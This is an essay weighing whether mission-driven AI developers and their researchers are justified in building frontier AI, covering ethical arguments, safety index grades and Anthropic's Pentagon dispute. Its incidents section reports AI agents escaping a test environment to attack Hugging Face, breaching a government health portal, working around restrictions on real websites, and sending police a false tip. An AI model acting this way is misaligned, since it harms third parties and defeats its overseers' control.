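The 5% figure is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. If nobody yet knows how to control a very powerful AI, a careful developer might face a risk of 18% where a careless one faces 20%. Joining would then lower the total risk only to 19.3%, and the benefit would vanish if the other developers' risk rose from 20% to 21%. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger should expect care to make about this much difference, or less.

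These figures also rely on the assumption that only the first AI matters. Suppose several developers release similar systems, any of which could cause a catastrophe. If the careless developers together create a 20% risk and the careful one adds an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.8 × 0.95), or 24%, so the careful developer has raised the risk by four percentage points. Amodei would answer that a well-built AI is one of the best defences against a badly built one. That defence might easily reduce the risk by more than that, but this is a different argument from the one about getting there first.

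Nobody knows the real numbers, and a developer's leaders are badly placed to estimate them. They would have to judge their own carefulness, their rivals' recklessness and their own effect on those rivals. People usually err in their own favour on such judgements, and doing so on any of the three makes joining look better than it is.

### Whether a researcher should take the job

Most people who face this choice are researchers with a job offer, not founders. A developer with thousands of staff will carry on whether or not they accept.

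The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 baked beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

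Glover concludes that we have to count each person's share of a harm even when it is too small to notice. If 1,000 researchers together bring a dangerous model forward by a year, each of them accounts for nearly nine hours, and that share matters if the year did.

"Someone else will do it if I don't" has some force as an excuse, because refusing may not prevent any of the harm. Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George is an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

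A utilitarian apparently has to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought that George could be right to refuse. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that requiring George to set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful is an attack on his integrity. It treats him as a mere channel between other people's projects and the best outcome.

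One could reply that George is putting his integrity ahead of other people's lives, since the weapons may kill more people if the enthusiast takes the job. Glover similarly worried about people who care more about staying out of an evil than about how much of it there is. But Williams's point has some force even for someone who cares only about outcomes, because a person who has got used to doing work they believe is wrong may do little to restrain it after five years.

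An AI researcher can have a stronger case for joining than George does. George's laboratory exists to make weapons, and the most he can do is make them badly, whereas a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities may do work that everyone would want done. But the replacement argument also applies to the good a researcher does. Someone who says "they would have hired another engineer to make the model stronger" should expect that the company would have hired another safety tester too. To claim a benefit, they need some reason to think they would do the job differently from the next candidate.

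Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write *Claude's Constitution*, publicly explained his reasons in unusual detail when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that AI's benefits did not yet justify it. In his view, only the prospect that someone else would build superintelligence could justify trying to build it.

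He joined Anthropic anyway, mainly to help design Claude's character, which he thought he was well suited to do. He guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm, partly because the world seemed worse when he imagined it without the company. But he acknowledged that this thought experiment must also include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which might be safety work at other companies, in universities or in government.

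Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on Anthropic doing good overall. Employees normally help their employer do whatever it is doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful, but a particular job can be an exception. This is sensible, but almost anyone in a safety role could say it, and a company can benefit from employing many such people without changing what it does.

Carlsmith also considered the prisoner's dilemma. If developers all reason alike, perhaps each should do what it wants all of them to do, and stop. He replied that some of the others say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint. This is a good reply about those developers, but a weaker one about those that are racing because Anthropic is.

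Carlsmith's critics focused on money. One argued that a person who helps to judge whether an AI is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest, but he planned to accept shares for the time being because he wanted to be able to give money away and, he admitted, because he also valued his own security and freedom. An Anthropic employee said that they hardly ever thought about their shares when they argued for something costly. Another critic answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them, which is surely right. Others thought that spending every day with colleagues who believe in the company might distort a person's judgement more than shares do, a problem that refusing the shares would not solve.

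Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he didn't list the conditions for leaving, and one reader asked what would have to happen first. A researcher who joins a developer because someone worse would otherwise build the technology should write down such conditions before receiving any shares, because that argument holds only while the employer is better than the alternative.

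### From "safer" to "permissible"

Even if a developer lowers the total risk from 20% to 15% by joining, it may still not be permissible to join. A hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that the next killer would have been crueller, even if that is true.

Unlike the killer, a developer intends nobody's death and may be trying hard to prevent it, so the doctrine of double effect does not forbid what it does in the same way. But the developer still puts people in danger. In the example, nearly two percentage points of the remaining risk come from the careful developer's own AI, and the people who would die if it went wrong never agreed to the risk. Good intentions don't make up for that lack of consent, just as they don't entitle a doctor to test a drug on people without their knowledge.

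Defenders reply that ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aeroplanes occasionally crash into houses. If each of us could veto any risk that others impose on us, nobody could light a stove in a block of flats. So imposing a risk without consent can't always be wrong.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, pedestrians put up with the risk from cars because most of them also drive or ride in one, and everyone gets their groceries by road. The law sets speed limits, and drivers carry insurance to compensate the people they hit.

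Frontier AI currently fits this description badly. Its benefits may be very widespread, but a few companies decide how much risk to take and keep much of the profit. Compensation is also doubtful. Nobody would be left to compensate if the worst predictions came true, and Anthropic warned in an amended stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

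A better reply for the careful developer is that people are already in danger. If a person faces a 20% risk from the careless developers, the careful one offers to cut it to 15%, and nearly everyone would accept if asked. The argument is strong when the catastrophe would kill everybody, because everybody's risk then falls by the same amount. With smaller disasters, some people may be worse off. An accident at the careful developer might start an epidemic in a city that the careless developers would never have harmed, and its inhabitants could fairly object that the developer had endangered them to make others safer.

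This imaginary consent also assumes a choice between 20% and 15%, and people might well answer that they would prefer neither. They might accept the careful developer's help only on conditions, such as that it tells them what it finds, supports rules that would bind everyone, and stops if the others do. So the counterfactual defence may justify taking part, but not on whatever terms the developer likes.

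People who are dying now have not agreed to wait while AI developers slow down, either. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Many philosophers would say it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, which favours the people at risk from AI over those who hope for a cure. Not everyone accepts that distinction, and it gets harder to accept as the number of people waiting for a cure grows.

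In practice, billions of people can consent only through some kind of government. Colson told TIME that Anthropic had designed its structure well, but that such company structures were "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern AGI. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, wrote in 2024 that even well-meant self-regulation would be unenforceable without outside oversight. Amodei has since written that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. Elected governments have mostly let the companies proceed, but that is at most weak consent, since hardly anyone has voted on the matter and the people at risk live in every country.

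On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*). They are suing under a Californian law against unfair competition, and claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. The groups say they have had to divert money from other work to deal with the threat.

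Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", Musk on "civilization destruction", and Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably lead to the end of the world. It also lists recent incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

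The quotations prove less than they seem to. Amodei's 25% is an estimate of the danger worldwide, not of Anthropic's share of it, and a company that really is reducing a risk can't be said to impose it. But this defence is much weaker against a claim that covers all five companies. Each can say that the other four would carry on without it, and an order that stopped all five would make that false. The complaint makes a similar point when it objects that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

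The non-profits do not distinguish between mission-driven developers and others, and their list of defendants even includes the OpenAI Foundation. This is consistent if the wrong is imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, because the public has not consented to the risk, whatever the developer's motive.

Nobody elected the four non-profits either, and it is odd for a single judge to decide this for the rest of the world. The companies can also still point to DeepSeek, which a Californian court could not easily stop. If Chinese developers took the lead and were less careful, the order would have removed five sources of danger but left people facing a worse one, which they had not agreed to either.

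## Whether mission-driven developers have behaved differently

The counterfactual defence works only for a developer that stays careful when caution hurts its business. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now faced several decisions of this kind. Outsiders cannot directly observe the motives of the people who run these companies, but they can compare the companies' conduct with that of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI.

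### How much an action reveals

Call a developer sincere if the people who run it would give up a lot of money for the mission when the two conflict. Suppose 100 of 200 developers are sincere, and 95 of the sincere ones and 90 of the others publish a mission statement. Then 95 of the 185 developers with a mission statement are sincere, so learning that a developer has one should raise our confidence that it is sincere from 50% to only 51%.

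Refusing a lucrative contract that conflicts with the mission is much better evidence of sincerity. Suppose that 60 of the sincere developers would refuse one, but only 15 of the others would. Of the 75 that would refuse, 60 are sincere, so a refusal raises the estimate to 80%. Under Bayes' rule, the result depends on how much more likely sincere developers are to refuse (here four times), however admirable the refusal looks.

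| What the developer does | Sincere developers that would do it | Other developers that would do it | Chance that it is sincere, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a mission statement | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Makes a costly refusal | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Could make a costly refusal but doesn't | 40% | 85% | 32% |
| Makes a refusal that also wins customers | 60% | 45% | 57% |

The last row matters a great deal in AI, because a reputation for safety helps developers sell models and recruit researchers. If refusing is good publicity, developers that care only about money also have a reason to refuse.

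These percentages are invented, and someone who distrusts a company will choose different ones. They also measure only sincerity. A sincere developer may be overconfident, and since accidents are bad for business, an insincere one may still be careful.

### Grades and promises

The broadest comparison of the companies' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, on a scale from F (0 points) to A (4 points).

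| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

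The two mission-driven developers rank first and second, as their defenders would predict. But OpenAI scores only 0.27 points above Google DeepMind, while Google DeepMind scores 0.69 points above Meta. The gap between these two ordinary listed companies is more than twice the gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which is under a charity's control.

The lead is also small in "existential safety", where the mission ought to matter most. This category covers a company's plans for AI that might escape human control. Anthropic and OpenAI scored a third of a grade higher than Google DeepMind, and the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three.

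Using these grades to judge unusual legal structures is partly circular, because one of the governance indicators measures whether a company's structure puts safety ahead of profit. Without the governance grade, the other five grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic still has a clear lead, but OpenAI is barely ahead of Google DeepMind.

The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves or easily tell poor safety from poor disclosure. A company can also gain credit just by filling in the institute's survey, which xAI did not do this time. The evidence predates the incidents of the summer and autumn.

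In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments that companies made to the American government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no tests, and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had passed them by the end of 2024. OpenAI passed 25 tests, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22 and Meta 20. The average company passed 16. xAI had not signed the commitments.

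The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, so a gap of one or two tests between OpenAI and Google means little. The mission-driven companies also didn't do better on every test. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal arrangements for sharing information with the government, and only they tested for every danger on the White House's list. But Google passed the test of whether a company gives its trust and safety teams real power, which OpenAI and Anthropic both failed.

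Companies' promises are easier to measure than their conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' published safety policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, against a median of 18%, and was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in any detail. The scores cover only the published policies, so a company could get the same score without keeping any of its promises.

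Vague wording makes broken promises hard to prove. In February 2026, Google released an update to the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's policy calls for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when Model Republic asked Google whether it had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. No independent body could decide whether the policy required new evaluations.

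### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

One refusal by Anthropic fits the worked example well. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its account from a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

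Amodei argued in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails that "don't exist today". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. On his account, the dispute was about who decides. He said the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Common Dreams.

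Anthropic gave up little in losing the contract, which was worth about 1.2% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The supply-chain label was a bigger threat, because Anthropic could not know beforehand how many other customers would leave because of it. The label turned out to be fairly narrow. A week after the refusal, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers.

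The refusal also had benefits. Common Dreams reports that several Anthropic employees and outside experts praised Amodei for standing on principle, which is useful to a company that competes for idealistic researchers. But a company that cared only about money would have defied the government for good publicity only if it were very confident in that publicity's value. The refusal probably falls between the 57% and the 80% in the table.

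The refusal was also quite limited. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic supported every lawful national-security use of AI apart from the two exceptions, and Amodei later offered to keep supplying Claude at a nominal price while the Pentagon found a replacement. The Safety Index reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The refusal shows that Anthropic will accept losses to keep two limits, but it is weak evidence of how the company weighs harms those limits don't cover.

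A mission alone does not explain Anthropic's refusal, because OpenAI has one too. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth saying he would blacklist Anthropic. Amodei wrote that even OpenAI later called the deal confusing, so OpenAI may not have accepted exactly what Anthropic refused. Both companies once banned military uses of their models, as did Google DeepMind and Meta, and all four have since dropped those bans. xAI has promised to serve the military "without ideological constraints".

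Critics could also see the refusal as hubris, since a private company set limits on an elected government. The courts have disagreed about whether the government could punish the company for refusing. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

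The dissenting judge replied that the government may not use this law to blacklist a supplier for openly enforcing limits on its product (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case.

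The majority was right that a supplier with firm principles is less predictable for a customer who doesn't share them. But Anthropic had written its limits into the contract, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Refusing to sell something also imposes much less on other people than exposing them to a dangerous technology without asking.

### A weaker pledge and a six-week delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. A Safety Index reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

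Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, the only effect is to change who leads the field. That argument was about as strong when the company made its original pledge, unless it expected its rivals to make the same promise and keep it. Outsiders relied on the pledge because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

The change does little to distinguish Anthropic from conventional developers, though, because the reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Suppose that 60% of sincere developers and 80% of the others would weaken such a pledge under this much competition. Someone who was 80% sure after the Pentagon dispute that Anthropic was sincere should be 75% sure after it weakened its pledge.

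Anthropic's stock-market filing is further evidence that the company feels this pressure. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In October 2026 he concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself.

Anthropic slowed down slightly a month later. On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model's goals match what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research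 on making AI more capable.

The training delay probably has only a small direct effect on safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, and its rivals have not stopped.

However, the delay's value as evidence of motive depends on how much it costs Anthropic, which is hard to judge from outside. Six weeks of idle computers would be extremely expensive, but Anthropic can use the chips for other research or to serve customers. The pause in releases may cost more because it postpones sales. The timing also weakens the evidence somewhat, because Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company already had the investors' money.

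### Incidents and how the companies reported them

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

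*OpenAI Report Card* connects the attack to the loss of OpenAI's safety teams. The company dissolved four in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and, shortly before the attack, Preparedness. This looks bad for a company with a safety mission, but a company can dissolve a team and have its members do the same work elsewhere, perhaps closer to the engineers who build the models. The staff and computing power devoted to safety before and after each change would be better evidence.

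OpenAI published a good deal about its failures, but it began only after the Hugging Face attack, when regulators and journalists were already asking questions. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of its agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

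Anthropic's record is similar in kind. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes some of its research harder. In July, Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

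Both companies published embarrassing facts about themselves but were slow to tell some of the people affected. A developer with fewer published incidents is not necessarily safer, since it may have looked less carefully or kept quiet. If outsiders punish only the companies that report incidents, every developer has a reason to disclose less.

After the attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of stricter rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits, although it had opposed the state's AI safety law, SB 53, before it passed. The letter was fairly weak evidence of commitment, because new rules would bind OpenAI's competitors too. The company could have adopted independent audits straight away, without waiting for a law.

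### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

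Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models and had investigated the July attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Every AI developer has secrets it may reasonably protect, including details that would help someone attack its systems. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished the kind of contact that outside checks depend on. Some of the harm may occur either way, because an engineer with a worrying test result cannot tell which account is true and may keep quiet.

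Conventional developers have faced similar complaints. The Safety Index reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee from criticising the company, and Google DeepMind for complaints of retaliation. Here too, OpenAI's mission has not obviously made it behave differently.

### The limits of a comparison between five companies

The Safety Index ranking is much weaker evidence than it looks. If mission had no effect and five companies finished in a random order, two mission-driven companies would still take the first two places one time in ten. xAI could also count as mission-driven, since it once registered as a benefit corporation and its founder has warned about the dangers of AI for years. The mission-driven companies would then come first, second and last, which would make the evidence weaker still.

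Legal form is also hard to separate from the companies' other differences. Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they designed the trust, so they might have run an ordinary company much the same way. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which pay for reliability, while Meta's products mostly serve consumers. Google can fund AI research from advertising revenue, so it may be able to accept a delay more easily than a company that depends on selling its models.

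Regulation also complicates the comparison. A company that publishes a safety policy may simply be obeying California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. In China, companies follow binding rules and official standards and make fewer voluntary promises. DeepSeek's F in the Safety Index may partly reflect that difference, although the reviewers also found little sign that the company had a plan for the most serious risks.

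Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 index to C in the summer 2026 one, but its grade is still C+ in the newer index's text, so the fall may only be rounding. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without changing its legal form, and the reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company's leaders can matter even when its structure stays the same.

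The same is true of Anthropic's costly choices. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and announced the training delay, and the trust didn't have to overrule anyone in either case. These decisions are evidence about the motives of Anthropic's present leaders, but they don't show whether the trust could make a different chief executive do the same.
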